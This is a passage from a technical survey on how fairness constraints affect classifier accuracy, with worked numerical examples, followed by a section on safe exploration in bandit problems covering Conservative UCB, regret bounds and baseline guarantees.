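If 50 people in a group of 100 succeed and a rule selects only 20 people, it must miss at least 30 of the successes. If it selects 70, at least 20 of them must fail. In general, a group's error rate is at least the gap between its base rate and the share of the group that the rule selects. Let the base rates be p₁ and p₂, and let s be the share that the rule selects in both groups. Then

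error₁ + error₂ ≥ |p₁ − s| + |s − p₂| ≥ |p₁ − p₂|.

The last step holds because going from p₁ to p₂ through s can't be shorter than going directly. So at least one group has an error rate of at least half the difference between p₁ and p₂. If the selection rates may differ by up to δ, the same argument gives a bound on the sum of the two error rates that is lower by δ.

The bound is exact when outcomes are certain. Suppose the chances of success in the two groups of 100 were 1 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. The base rates would be 0.5 and 0.2, and the best rule would make no mistakes. Demographic parity would force 30 mistakes, so the two groups' error rates would add up to 0.3, exactly the difference in base rates. Accuracy would fall by 15 percentage points, compared with 9 in the original example. Better prediction therefore increases the accuracy lost to demographic parity here. It has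 the opposite effect with equal opportunity, because a perfect rule selects everyone who would succeed in either group and so meets the requirement without losing accuracy.

When outcomes are uncertain, the bound can be very weak. In the original example, the base rates are 0.5 and 0.32, so the groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.18. They already add up to 0.4 under the best unconstrained rule, and demographic parity raises the total to 0.58. Both totals are above 0.18, so the bound can't be used to show that the constraint increased error. For the COMPAS scores, the base rates differ by 12 percentage points, and the groups' error rates of roughly 36% and 33% add up to far more than that.

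Zhao and Gordon's bound also gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size. If one group makes up 5% of the population and bears all the extra errors, overall accuracy may barely change even though predictions for that group are poor.

### When one group is harder to predict

Outcomes are uncertain in most applications, and even the best rule makes mistakes. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, derives a limit on fairness from these unavoidable errors. The theorem covers any non-negative cost of decisions, such as an error rate, and measures fairness by a ratio. Take a group that makes up a share w of the population, and let m be the lowest average cost that any rule can achieve for it. Let ε be the average cost for everyone else divided by the group's own average cost, so that ε = 1 means equal costs. Than proves that

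- if ε is at most 1, the overall cost is at least ε × m;
- if ε is above 1, the overall cost is at least ε × (1 − w) × m.

If a rule lowers the group's accuracy by an average of a, it lowers everyone else's by εa, so overall accuracy falls by wa + (1 − w)εa. When ε is at most 1, this weighted average is at least εa. When ε is above 1, dropping wa gives a lower bound of (1 − w)εa. Since a is at least m, both bounds follow.

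Suppose a fifth of the population has an unavoidable error rate of 30% and the rest have one of 10%. The most accurate rule has an overall error rate of 14%. Requiring equal error rates raises the rate in both groups to at least 30%, which more than doubles the overall error. The additional errors all fall on the group that was easier to predict, and the other group is no better off.

The bound depends on the irreducible cost m, and it would disappear if some rule could predict the group perfectly, because m would then be zero. Than argues that real problems almost always contain noise or ambiguity, so m is usually positive. But a positive m is not enough to create a trade-off. One group must also be harder to predict than the other. In the two groups of 100, the best rule has an error rate of 20% in each group, so requiring equal error rates loses no accuracy. The best possible rule is therefore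 also fair by the theorem's own measure, which contradicts Than's summary that every rule is "either bad or unfair".

Than proves the same inequality for a restricted class of models, where m is the lowest cost that any model in the class can achieve for the group. A model too simple to capture a group's behaviour can therefore create a trade-off even when outcomes are certain, and a more flexible model could remove it.

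### When equal opportunity leaves no useful accuracy

Requiring equal opportunity does not lower the best achievable accuracy when outcomes are certain. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) show in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* that when outcomes are uncertain, there are populations for which no rule that satisfies equal opportunity is more accurate than giving everyone the same answer.

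One of their examples, scaled to 800 people, has these chances of success:

| | People | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 300 | 0.45 |
| First group | 100 | 0.75 |
| Second group | 200 | 0.75 |
| Second group | 200 | 0.80 |

The most accurate rule rejects the 300 people with a 0.45 chance of success, accepts the rest, and is 68.75% accurate. It accepts everyone in the second group who would succeed but only about 36% of those in the first group. Accepting all 800 people satisfies equal opportunity and is 65% accurate.

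No rule that satisfies equal opportunity is more accurate than accepting everyone. Rejecting a person in the first group with a 0.45 chance of success gains 0.1 expected correct answers, and lowering that group's true positive rate by one percentage point this way gains about 0.5. Equal opportunity then requires the same reduction in the second group, where everyone is likely to succeed, and this loses about 2.1.

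Accuracy falls by less than four percentage points, but the resulting rule uses no information about the applicants. A rule can therefore become useless even when its accuracy drops only slightly.

Pinzón and colleagues also give a condition that prevents this. If each group contains some people whose chance of success is above 0.5 and some whose chance is below 0.5, at least one fair rule is more accurate than giving everyone the same answer. The second group in their example fails the condition because all its members are likely to succeed. The two groups of 100 meet it, and the fair rule there is 74.4% accurate, compared with 59% for rejecting everyone. The improvement the condition guarantees could be tiny. Pinzón and colleagues leave open whether populations in which no fair rule improves on a constant answer must themselves be unfair in some sense.

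### Finding the best fair classifier

In practice, a learner has to estimate the probabilities from data. Hardt and colleagues propose training a score without a fairness constraint and then adjusting its thresholds. If the score is the true probability, this gives the best possible rule under equal opportunity or equalized odds. They prove that if the score is only approximately right, the additional loss is at most a fixed multiple of the score's error. They measure that error as the largest difference between the distributions of the learned and ideal scores within any group and outcome.

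That guarantee is of little use when the score is poor. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) show in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* that adjusting a predictor after training can give a result far worse than the best fair predictor. They conclude that fairness has to be part of training. They describe a training procedure that makes nearly optimal use of the data, but argue that it is computationally intractable. They therefore relax equalized odds to a condition on averages and correlations, which makes efficient learning possible.

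*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) turns fair classification into a series of ordinary classification problems in which each training example has its own penalty for each possible answer. Standard software can solve these problems for several common types of model. The method produces a randomised classifier with the lowest training error among those that satisfy the constraint.

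Such a classifier may need to randomise for the same reason as the learner in the two-action problem. In the two groups of 100, the employer can penalise each selection from A and reward each selection from B by the same amount. Any amount below 0.6 leaves the selections unchanged and any amount above it overshoots parity, so only randomising between the two resulting classifiers gives equal selection rates with 71% accuracy.

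The reduction is consistent with the hardness result because it assumes that the learner can solve the ordinary classification problems, which can themselves be intractable in the worst case. A developer who already has a good method for ordinary classification can reuse it under a fairness constraint, but must run it several times.

Estimation error adds a further loss when data are limited. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) study a single linear model that must serve two groups. Lenders in the United States often must use a single model because the law is commonly read as forbidding separate ones. The paper shows that estimation error can raise one group's error while lowering the other's, so the lender gets a different balance between the groups' errors from the one it chose. The gap between the chosen and actual errors shrinks in inverse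 proportion to the square root of the number of observations from each group.

Than makes a much stronger claim, that strict limits on the ratio of two groups' errors can require exponentially many observations even without noise. The proof divides most of the population into so many parts that the learner never sees at least half of them, and assigns their labels at random. The learner has a large error on such a population whether or not it has to be fair, so the proof doesn't isolate the effect of fairness. The theorem also shows only that the ratio is at least 1/4, so the two groups' errors could still be equal.

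### What determines the size of the loss

With unlimited data, the accuracy lost to a fairness constraint depends on how far the most accurate unconstrained classifier is from meeting it. If that classifier already meets the constraint, no accuracy is lost, as *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) confirms for limits on the gap between groups. *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021) shows that, for yes-or-no decisions, the constraint changes the decision threshold only if the unconstrained classifier is unfair.

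Beyond that point, Menon and Williamson show that the total loss is the sum of the losses from each changed decision, each proportional to the distance between the person's probability and the original threshold. The total therefore depends on more than the size of the gap between groups. If the chances in the two groups of 100 were 0.55 and 0.45, the best rule would still select 50% of A and 20% of B, and demographic parity would still require 30 changes. But each change would lose only 0.1 correct answers, and accuracy would fall from 55% to 53.5%.

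They also prove that, for fairness measures such as the difference in selection rates, the loss grows at a constant or increasing rate as the requirement gets stricter. In the example, the rate is constant because each of the 30 changes reduces accuracy by the same amount. When people's probabilities are spread out, the best rule changes the borderline decisions first, so the first steps towards equal rates reduce accuracy very little and the last ones reduce it the most.

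## When a fairness constraint costs nothing or helps

The employer choosing between the two groups of 100 knew each applicant's true chance of success. Most employers can learn only from past records, and if those records are wrong about one group, a fairness constraint can raise accuracy. A constraint also need not reduce accuracy if it only requires accurate predictions within each group, if the existing system leaves useful information unused, or if several models predict about equally well.

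### Biased records

Suppose groups A and B are equally able. Each has 50 people with a 0.8 chance of success and 50 with a 0.2 chance. The records for A are correct, but half of B's successes appear as failures, perhaps because prejudiced managers wrote the evaluations. B's recorded chances of success are therefore 0.4 and 0.1. Both are below 0.5, so an unconstrained learner accepts A's strong applicants and rejects everyone in B.

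If the learner must select applicants from both groups at the same rate, it accepts the strong applicants in both. Measured against the records, accepting a strong applicant from B loses 0.2 correct predictions on average, while rejecting one from A loses 0.6.

| | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 77.5% | 65% |
| Equal selection rates | 72.5% | 80% |

A test on the records would show the constraint lowering accuracy by five percentage points. It actually raises accuracy by 15 points, to the highest level any rule can reach here. The set-inclusion argument still holds, because the constraint did lower the best score on the measure the learner maximised, which was agreement with faulty records.

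Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove a general result of this kind for equal opportunity. Let η be the share of people for whom even the best rule is wrong, r the share of the population in group B, and ν the share of B's successes that appear as failures. If mislabelling is the only fault in the data, their condition simplifies to

2rν(1 − η) < 1 − 2η.

When this condition holds, the rule that scores best on the faulty records while satisfying equal opportunity is the truly most accurate rule. With η = 0.2 and r = 0.5, as in the example, the constraint works as long as fewer than three quarters of B's successes are mislabelled. Beyond that point, the learner scores better on the records by rejecting everyone in both groups. If B were only a quarter of the population, the constraint would work unless all of B's successes were mislabelled, because A's correct records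 would carry more weight.

The learner doesn't need to know how many labels are wrong. Random mislabelling removes the same proportion of successes among B's strong and weak applicants, so the best rule still accepts 80% of B's recorded successes, as it does in A. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) show that Blum and Stangl's condition is necessary as well as sufficient. They also derive a condition for equal selection rates, and the example meets it.

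### Matching the constraint to the fault

Equalized odds would not have helped. Half of B's successes now count as failures, so the best rule appears to have a false positive rate of 40% in B and 20% in A, and the constraint rules it out.

Equal selection rates can fail too if the data have a different fault. Suppose half of B's successes are missing from the records. B's 50 strong applicants shrink to 30 in the records, 20 of whom succeeded, and the 50 weak ones shrink to 45, five of whom succeeded. The strong applicants still look more likely than not to succeed, so an unconstrained learner finds the best rule. But that rule selects 40% of the B applicants in the records and 50% of the A applicants. To equalise these rates, the learner would also accept about a sixth of B's weak applicants, and true accuracy would fall from 80% to 77.5%. Equal opportunity would leave the best rule in place,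 since the rule accepts the same share of recorded successes in B (20 of 25) as in A. Blum and Stangl judge demographic parity inadequate because of cases like this.

All these results assume that the groups truly have equal base rates and equally accurate best rules. Blum and Stangl accept that this may be unrealistic in some settings, but they point to alleged crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates.

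If the groups do differ, the constraint can lower accuracy further. In the earlier example, only 20 of B's 100 applicants are strong. If half of B's successes are again recorded as failures, the unconstrained learner rejects everyone in B and has a true accuracy of 74%. Under equal selection rates, the learner accepts 20 strong applicants from each group, which lowers true accuracy to 71%.

### Tests with two sets of labels

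Testing these predictions requires data with both biased and unbiased labels. Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness*, created such data by simulation. In one experiment, they treated the reoffending labels in the COMPAS records as correct and sampled the records so that both groups had the same base rate. They then corrupted the labels, trained several classifiers on them and measured fairness by the ratio of selection rates. The fairer classifiers scored worse on the corrupted labels but better on the original ones, where their advantage grew with the amount of corruption.

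Wick and colleagues repeated the experiment without equalising the base rates. The fairness methods then lowered accuracy when few labels were corrupt and raised it only when many were. So a constraint based on a false assumption about the groups can still help if enough labels are corrupt.

In their third experiment, the training sample left out some of the protected group's positive cases. Two fairness methods that used statistics from this sample overcompensated and became unfair to the other group. A method that equalised average predictions on a large, representative unlabelled sample stayed almost perfectly fair and was more accurate than the ordinary classifier. However, *How to be fair?*, a 2024 study of label and selection bias, finds that reweighing, one of the two methods that overcompensated, does correct selection bias but not label bias, so it isn't settled which method suits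 which bias.

Simulated corruption follows whatever pattern the researchers choose. *ABCFair* (2024) avoids this problem by using a school performance dataset with both biased and unbiased labels. It compares several fairness methods trained on the biased labels. As fairness increased, accuracy fell on the biased labels but rose on the unbiased ones. The methods with the best apparent trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so a developer who picks a method by its score on biased data may pick the wrong one. This is only one dataset, but it shows the same reversal as the theory.

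Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, consider data in which the labels are right but the features are noisier for a disadvantaged group, as when a test measures that group's ability less precisely. They prove that any fair classifier with less than the best accuracy on the given data is both fair and optimally accurate on some ideal distribution of data. Because such a distribution always exists, its existence is not evidence that a lender's real applicants resemble it. A lender that claims its data are biased needs independent evidence of the bias, such as an audit of past evaluations.

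### Constraints that demand accuracy within groups

A fairness constraint can leave performance intact even when the labels are correct and the groups differ. In 2018, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced multicalibration, which extends calibration from a few groups to a very large collection of overlapping ones, such as women over 60 or recent immigrants with no credit history. Multiaccuracy, a weaker condition, requires only that each group's average score match its base rate.

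If each person's score equals their true probability, both requirements hold in every group. The best possible predictor therefore already satisfies them, so imposing them does not lower the best achievable performance.

They can also improve an imperfect predictor. Suppose a lender gives 1,000 people a score of 0.3, and 200 of them belong to a group in which 50% of people with that score repay. Raising those 200 scores to 0.5 repairs the violation. It also reduces the average squared error for those people by 0.04, the square of the correction. In general, if the people in a set all have the score v and their average outcome is v + δ, changing their score to v + δ lowers their average squared error by

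2δ × δ − δ² = δ².

Each repair lowers the predictor's squared error, which can't fall below zero, so a learner that repairs only violations above a fixed size in groups above a fixed size must eventually finish. Repairs also can't make yes-or-no decisions with a cutoff of 0.5 less accurate, because everyone in the repaired set had the same decision before the repair, and afterwards they all get the one that is right for the majority.

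To achieve multicalibration, a learner still has to find the groups for which its predictions are miscalibrated. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that searching a rich collection of groups is about as hard as a standard form of machine learning. The learner also needs enough data from each group to distinguish a real violation from chance. Multicalibration therefore doesn't lower the best achievable performance, but it does make learning take more computation and data.

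Multicalibrated scores still violate the balance conditions when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. They also reproduce bias in the records. If the records show half of B's successes as failures, multicalibration pushes B's scores towards the recorded chances of 0.4 and 0.1.

### Room to improve both groups

Requiring equal error rates can reduce accuracy a lot or very little, depending on what information the system has about people. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, call one algorithm more accurate than another if it has lower error in both groups, and fairer if the gap between the groups' errors is smaller. An algorithm is on their fairness-accuracy frontier if no other algorithm with the same inputs can reduce either group's error, or the gap, without increasing another of the three. Below the frontier, such an improvement is possible.

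The frontier has one of two shapes, depending on the inputs. The inputs are group-balanced if the best algorithm for each group gives that group a lower error than the other group. Otherwise they are group-skewed, which can happen when they describe one group more precisely. If the inputs are group-balanced, no point on the frontier is worse for both groups than another, so a policy that raises both groups' errors is never justified, however much the designer values fairness. If the inputs are group-skewed, there can be a part of the frontier where narrowing the gap between the groups' errors requires raising both.

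One of their examples can be recast as a medical test. Half of each group has a disease, and the test is right for 75% of Red patients and 67% of Blue patients. Following the test is best for both groups and gives error rates of 25% and 33%, so the inputs are skewed. If the algorithm isn't given a patient's group, it can equalise the error rates only by ignoring the test, which raises both to 50%. If it is given the group, it can leave Blue's error rate at 33% and raise Red's to match by ignoring the test for some Red patients.

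More information can further reduce the loss of accuracy. Suppose a second test is right for 90% of Blue patients and no better than a coin flip for Red ones. The inputs are now group-balanced. Even without knowing any patient's group, a hospital could use the first test for a random 83% of patients and the second test for the rest. Both groups would then have an error rate of about 29%. Compared with using the first test alone, Blue patients would be better off, Red patients would be somewhat worse off, and the average error would barely change.

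Regulators often ban an input. Liang and colleagues study a regulator who controls the inputs while someone else picks the most accurate algorithm. If the algorithm is allowed to use group identity, banning any other input that matters for decisions is worse for the regulator than passing on a less precise version of it, whatever weight the regulator gives to fairness. If the algorithm is not allowed to use group identity, as in university admissions in California and Michigan, some regulators could do better by banning test scores.

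Limited data also keep a system off the frontier. Fallah and colleagues show that in a linear model, the overall loss from estimation grows with the square of the error in the coefficients, while each group's own loss can change in direct proportion to that error. Halving the error cuts the overall loss from estimation to a quarter but may only halve the change in each group's loss. A lender that checks only overall loss could therefore miss a substantial change in how losses are distributed between groups.

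They also work out which group the lender should collect more data from. If the lender knows how applicants' features are distributed, it should sample more from a group that has more weight in its objective, noisier outcomes or more varied features. All else equal, a group whose outcomes have twice the standard deviation should supply twice as many observations. If the lender must also estimate the feature distribution, and features predict repayment very differently in the two groups, a more even split is better. Data from either group improve the shared model, so collecting more from one does not have to harm the other.

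### Choosing among equally accurate models

Several systems may tie for the highest overall accuracy. Suppose an employer is choosing from two groups of 100 applicants. Group A has 40 people with a 0.8 chance of success, and group B has 25. Each group also has 20 people with a chance of exactly 0.5, and everyone else has a chance of 0.2. Accepting or rejecting the people with a 0.5 chance doesn't change expected accuracy. The employer can therefore accept the 40 strongest applicants from A, and the 25 strongest from B along with 15 of B's applicants who have a 0.5 chance. This selects 40% of each group, and no other rule has higher expected accuracy.

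Exact ties are rare, but near ties are common when many people have chances close to the threshold. Separately trained models can also be about equally accurate overall but make mistakes on different people. In discrimination law, a less discriminatory alternative is a fairer option that serves the same purpose. Fallah and colleagues describe research that applies this idea to models by looking for one that is fairer than the original and just as accurate.

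This works only if one of the near-best models is fairer, and no theorem guarantees that. The earlier example, where every chance is either 0.8 or 0.2, has no borderline cases to use.

Equal accuracy is also hard to verify. If two models disagree on 10% of cases and a developer compares them on 1,000 people, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about one percentage point, so a real loss of one point could easily go unnoticed. The developer also needs new data to check the chosen model's fairness, because when many models are compared on one test set, the fairest result is probably due partly to luck.

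### Evidence from public services

In 2021, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani measured the trade-off between fairness and accuracy in four areas where a programme can help only a limited number of cases: mental health outreach to people who had been in jail, housing inspections, support for students and crowdfunding for schools. They measured accuracy as the share of selected cases that needed help, and fairness by comparing how likely those in need were to be selected in each group. They trained models without a fairness constraint and then chose a separate cutoff for each group, keeping the total number of selections fixed. This substantially reduced disparities in all four areas, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

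This result fits the theory of fair thresholds, since small shifts in the cutoffs change only borderline decisions. If a programme with 500 places replaces 25 people who each have a 0.45 chance of needing help with 25 who each have a 0.42 chance, the expected number of correct selections falls by only 0.75.

*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) examines property taxes in the United States. Local assessors estimate what each home would sell for, and the tax is meant to be proportional to that value, but owners of cheaper homes tend to pay a higher share of their home's value. The usual reason is that assessors have too little information, so their estimates fall too close to the local average, overvaluing cheap homes and undervaluing expensive ones. Better predictions should therefore make the tax fairer.

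The study used 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023 and included two experiments. The first compared a model that used three property characteristics with one that used every characteristic available in the county. The second added public census data about the neighbourhood to a model based on the county's existing assessments, and excluded states that cap assessment increases.

| | More property characteristics | Neighbourhood census data |
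|---|---|---|
| Counties tested | 2,059 | 1,619 |
| Significant change in both accuracy and fairness | 908 | 238 |
| Both improved | 907 | 229 |
| One improved and the other worsened | 1 | 9 |

The two goals almost always moved together when both changed significantly. But in the census experiment, they did not both change significantly in 85% of counties, so most counties showed no clear joint gain.

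Appeals can make property tax assessments more accurate on average but the tax less fair. A successful appeal against an assessment that is too high corrects a real error, but these corrections can be concentrated among expensive homes. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth.

### How far small trade-offs can be trusted

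The property tax study tested the effect of more information without imposing a fairness constraint, so its results can't show how much a constraint would reduce performance once a county had the better data. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that trade-offs may be more common where assessors already work near the frontier. A county far below it can improve both performance and fairness, but as its models improve, it may reach a point where further gains in one reduce the other.

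Poor optimisation can also make a fairness constraint appear to reduce accuracy more than it has to. Kamani, Forsati and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pareto Efficient Fairness in Supervised Learning* that common methods for constrained training can produce a model that another model beats on both fairness and accuracy. Part of the measured loss then comes from the training method. To isolate the constraint's effect, a developer has to compare the best constrained and unconstrained models that the same inputs allow.

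A small loss may also mean that the requirement was mild. Rodolfa and colleagues equalised the chance of selection across groups only among people in need, which lets a programme select different shares of groups with different levels of need. In the lending data of Hardt and colleagues, a similar requirement reduced profit far less than equal selection rates did. The evidence from public services makes it implausible that fairness always reduces performance substantially, but it doesn't show that stricter requirements would reduce it only slightly.

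Biased records call for more caution than the other problems because neither a better model nor more data of the same kind would reveal the mistake. In the first example, even a perfectly optimised learner with unlimited records would appear to lose five points under the constraint, when the constraint actually produced a gain of 15. An apparent loss is evidence of a real one only if the performance measure counts what the constraint protects. A capability benchmark that omits safety does not meet this condition.

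## Safe exploration in bandit problems

An employer can test a hiring rule on past records without hiring anyone, but a learner without records has to gather data by acting, and its experiments can do harm. The multi-armed bandit is the simplest model of this situation. In each round, the learner picks one of several actions and receives a reward that varies randomly around that action's unknown average. It never sees what the other actions would have earned.

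Safety constraints reduce performance in bandit problems because the learner has to take an untested action to find out whether it beats a trusted one. If the action is bad, the learner incurs the loss before it can tell. A constraint that limits such losses therefore also limits what the learner can find out.

### Keeping most of a default action's reward

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that earns money from clicks on its website. Its manager suspects that a new design would earn more than the current one, but the company can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any point. The current design is the default action, with average reward μ₀, and there are K alternatives. After every round t, the average rewards of the actions taken so far must add up to at least

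(1 − α)μ₀t,

where α is the share of the default's reward that the company can afford to lose, here 0.1. The best action always meets this constraint, since it earns at least as much as the default. The constraint is therefore slack, and anything it costs is a cost of learning.

The learner's budget is the amount by which its total reward exceeds the required minimum. Each round of the default adds αμ₀ to the budget on average. Trying an alternative with average reward μ changes the budget by μ − (1 − α)μ₀ on average, which is a loss if μ is below (1 − α)μ₀. If μ₀ is 0.5 and α is 0.1, the default adds 0.05 per round and an alternative that yields no reward uses up 0.45, so the learner needs about nine rounds of the default to build up enough budget for one such trial.

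Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, adds a budget check to a standard bandit algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound). In each round, it does the following:

1. It calculates a confidence interval for the average reward of each alternative.
2. It selects the action whose interval has the highest upper end, as UCB would.
3. It works out what the budget would be after taking that action, on the assumption that each alternative is worth only the lower end of its interval.
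4. It takes the selected action if this budget is at least zero, and takes the default otherwise.

Step 3 counts an untested alternative as worthless, so with the numbers above, the learner takes the default nine times and tries something new in the tenth round. As the learner tries a good alternative more often, the alternative's interval narrows and the lower end rises, so later trials need fewer default rounds to offset them. The learner never breaks the constraint as long as every interval contains the true average, which holds with a probability that the designer chooses.

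### How much the constraint adds to regret

Wu and colleagues bound the extra regret, or reward lost while learning, by counting how often the learner has to fall back on the default. Let Δ₀ be the gap between the best action's average reward and the default's, and let Δ be the same gap for one of the alternatives. After m trials of an alternative, its confidence interval extends √(L/m) on either side of the observed average, where L grows logarithmically with the number of rounds.

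- UCB selects the alternative only while the upper end of its interval is at least as high as the best action's true average. This requires 2√(L/m) to be at least Δ, so UCB tries the alternative at most about 4L/Δ² times.
- Each trial reduces the budget by at most Δ, for a total of 4L/Δ. The learner's caution about the alternative's true value takes up to another 2L/Δ, so the whole reduction is at most about 6L/Δ.
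- If Δ is very small, this figure is large, but the alternative is then better than the default and its trials replenish the budget. Taking both cases together, no alternative reduces the budget by more than about 12L/Δ₀.
- All K alternatives together reduce it by at most 12KL/Δ₀. Since each round of the default adds αμ₀, about 12KL/(αμ₀Δ₀) such rounds are enough.
- Each of those rounds loses Δ₀, so the extra regret is at most about 12KL/(αμ₀).

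The default's shortfall Δ₀ cancels out because a worse default loses more reward per round, but the learner needs it for fewer rounds. Total regret over n rounds is of order √(Kn) + K/(αμ₀), up to logarithmic factors. The √(Kn) term is the regret UCB would have without any constraint.

The penalty is smaller on easier problems. If the default is nearly as good as the best action and the alternatives are clearly worse, the learner rejects the alternatives after a few trials and loses very little by playing the default.

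A simpler approach is to build the whole budget first. The learner takes the default until its budget covers the most that UCB could lose, then runs UCB without further checks. UCB can lose about √(Kn), so this takes about √(Kn)/(αμ₀) rounds, and the constraint multiplies the regret instead of adding to it. With four alternatives, 10,000 rounds, μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the learner would take the default for about 4,000 rounds before trying anything else, while Conservative UCB's penalty would be about 80. Over a million rounds, the initial period on the default would grow to about 40,000 rounds, while Conservative UCB's penalty would grow only logarithmically.

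### The matching lower bound

No algorithm can do much better than Conservative UCB on every problem. Suppose each of the K alternatives is either better or worse than the default by a small amount Δ. The learner needs roughly 1/(4Δ²) trials of each alternative to tell which. If all K are worse, these trials lose K/(4Δ) in total, but the constraint allows a loss of only αμ₀n. The learner therefore can't reliably detect an improvement smaller than about K/(4αμ₀n) without risking a violation of the constraint. If it misses an improvement of that size, it loses K/(4αμ₀) over n rounds.

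Wu and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem. Unless α is extremely small, every algorithm that meets the constraint has, on some problem, an expected regret of at least the larger of

K/((16e + 8)αμ₀) and √(Kn)/√(16e + 8),

where 16e + 8 is about 51.5. For four alternatives, 10,000 rounds and μ₀ = 0.5, this gives:

| Share α that the learner may lose | Safety term | Ordinary learning term | Lower bound on regret |
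|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 28 | 28 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 28 | 28 |
| 0.001 | 155 | 28 | 155 |

The safety term is larger only when α is below about 0.0056. So a company that can risk 10% of its revenue faces the same lower bound as one with no constraint, while the bound for a company that can risk only 0.1% is more than five times as high.

The constants in such bounds are loose because they come from steps chosen to make the proof work. The true minimum regret may be several times higher, so the crossover at 0.0056 is only a rough guide. The upper bound is looser still. Wu and colleagues simulated a default worth 0.5 with alternatives worth 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. For 10,000 rounds and α = 0.1, the safety term in their regret guarantee is about 5,400, even with the tighter of their two confidence intervals. But any learner that meets the constraint earns at least 4,500 of a possible 6,000,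 so its regret is at most 1,500.

The simulations are more informative about ordinary problems. Conservative UCB's regret rose as α approached zero. With α at 0.1, its average regret per round was eventually almost as low as plain UCB's. A version that had to estimate the default's average reward did only slightly worse than one that knew it. An algorithm from Lattimore's *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (2015), which only has to meet the constraint by the last round, had low regret but broke the constraint early on. The lower bound also applies to that weaker requirement, so in the worst case, enforcing the constraint in every round rather than only by the last increases regret by at most a logarithmic factor. The difference can still be noticeable on a particular problem.

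### When the learner sees every outcome

Under full feedback, the learner sees what every action would have returned, just as an investor who holds only an index fund can look up the returns of every other fund. This makes a similar safety guarantee possible with almost no loss in performance, because the learner can keep taking the default action while it watches the alternatives, and switch once one has a clear lead. Lattimore describes earlier results for this setting in which the learner's regret relative to one chosen action stays below a constant, however many rounds there are, and its regret relative to the other actions is hardly higher than it would be without the guarantee.

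Lattimore proves a lower bound for bandit feedback, where the learner sees only the reward of the action it took. Suppose there are n rounds and an algorithm's worst-case regret relative to one action is B. If there are K other actions, its worst-case regret relative to at least one of them is at least of order nK/B. For example, with a default, four alternatives and 10,000 rounds, an algorithm that treats all actions equally has a worst-case regret of about 200 relative to each, ignoring constants. Reducing the regret relative to the default to 20 raises the regret relative to one of the alternatives to about 2,000. If the regret relative to the default must stay constant as n grows, the regret relative to every other action grows in proportion to n, so the learner essentially fails to learn.

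The same formula shows why the website's constraint carries a much smaller penalty. If the company may lose a share α of its revenue, its allowed regret relative to the default is αμ₀n. Dividing nK by this amount gives K/(αμ₀), the penalty derived above. It doesn't grow with n because a percentage allowance, unlike a fixed one, leaves room for more experiments as time goes on.

### Rewards that can change at any time

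The analysis so far assumes that each action's average reward stays the same. In an adversarial bandit problem, the rewards can follow any sequence, including one an opponent designed to mislead the learner. Wu and colleagues adapted their method to this setting by running a standard adversarial algorithm whenever the learner had earned enough reward to do so without risking the constraint, and playing the default action otherwise. Their bound on the extra regret rose from order K/(αμ₀) to order K/(αμ₀)², up to logarithms, or from 80 to 1,600 with the website's numbers. They left open whether the adversarial problem is harder or whether a better algorithm or analysis could lower the bound.

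Later work made progress by changing the baseline. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) starts from repeated two-player games such as poker. A player who always uses the minimax strategy, the best one against a perfect opponent, loses nothing on average in a symmetric game but may win nothing from a weak opponent. Learning from experience lets a player exploit the weak opponent, but the player may lose on the order of √T over T rounds to a strong one. Müller and colleagues wanted an algorithm that could exploit weak opponents while risking only a constant amount.

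The baseline is a strategy that chooses at random among all the actions, and δ is the lowest probability it gives to any of them. In rock-paper-scissors, the minimax strategy plays each move a third of the time, so δ is 1/3. The baseline guarantee limits the learner's expected total loss to at most 1 more than the baseline's, however long the game lasts and whatever the opponent does. Lattimore's impossibility result doesn't apply because it concerns a baseline that always takes the same action, for which δ would be zero. A baseline with a positive δ keeps trying every action, so the learner gets information about all of them even while it plays safe.

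The algorithm mixes the baseline with an ordinary learning algorithm. Let R be the most that the learning algorithm can lose in one phase. The learning algorithm starts with a weight of 1/R, so the mixture risks losing only 1 relative to the baseline. If the results show that the baseline is doing badly enough, the phase ends with the mixture at least 1 ahead. The weight then doubles, and the next phase risks 2. If that phase also ends with evidence against the baseline, the mixture gains another 2. It is then at least 3 ahead, so it can risk 4 in the next phase while its overall risk stays at 1.

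Müller and colleagues prove that their algorithm's regret over T rounds, relative to the best fixed action, is at most of order √T/δ, up to logarithms. They also prove that no algorithm with the baseline guarantee can always do better than order √(T/δ). For a million rounds and δ = 0.01, √T/δ is 100,000 and √(T/δ) is 10,000. In a three-card version of poker, their algorithm lost no money to the minimax strategy or to a standard learning algorithm over 1,000 rounds. It also learned to exploit an opponent who bluffed with every jack, while the minimax strategy gained nothing from that opponent.

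*Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) closed the gap between the two bounds. Its algorithm has constant regret relative to the baseline and regret of order √(T/δ) relative to the best action, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. How much the guarantee increases regret therefore depends on how evenly the baseline spreads its choices. With A actions and a baseline that picks each equally often, δ is 1/A and the regret is of order √(AT), the same as without the guarantee up to logarithmic factors. With five actions and δ = 0.01, the guarantee multiplies the regret by about 4.5.

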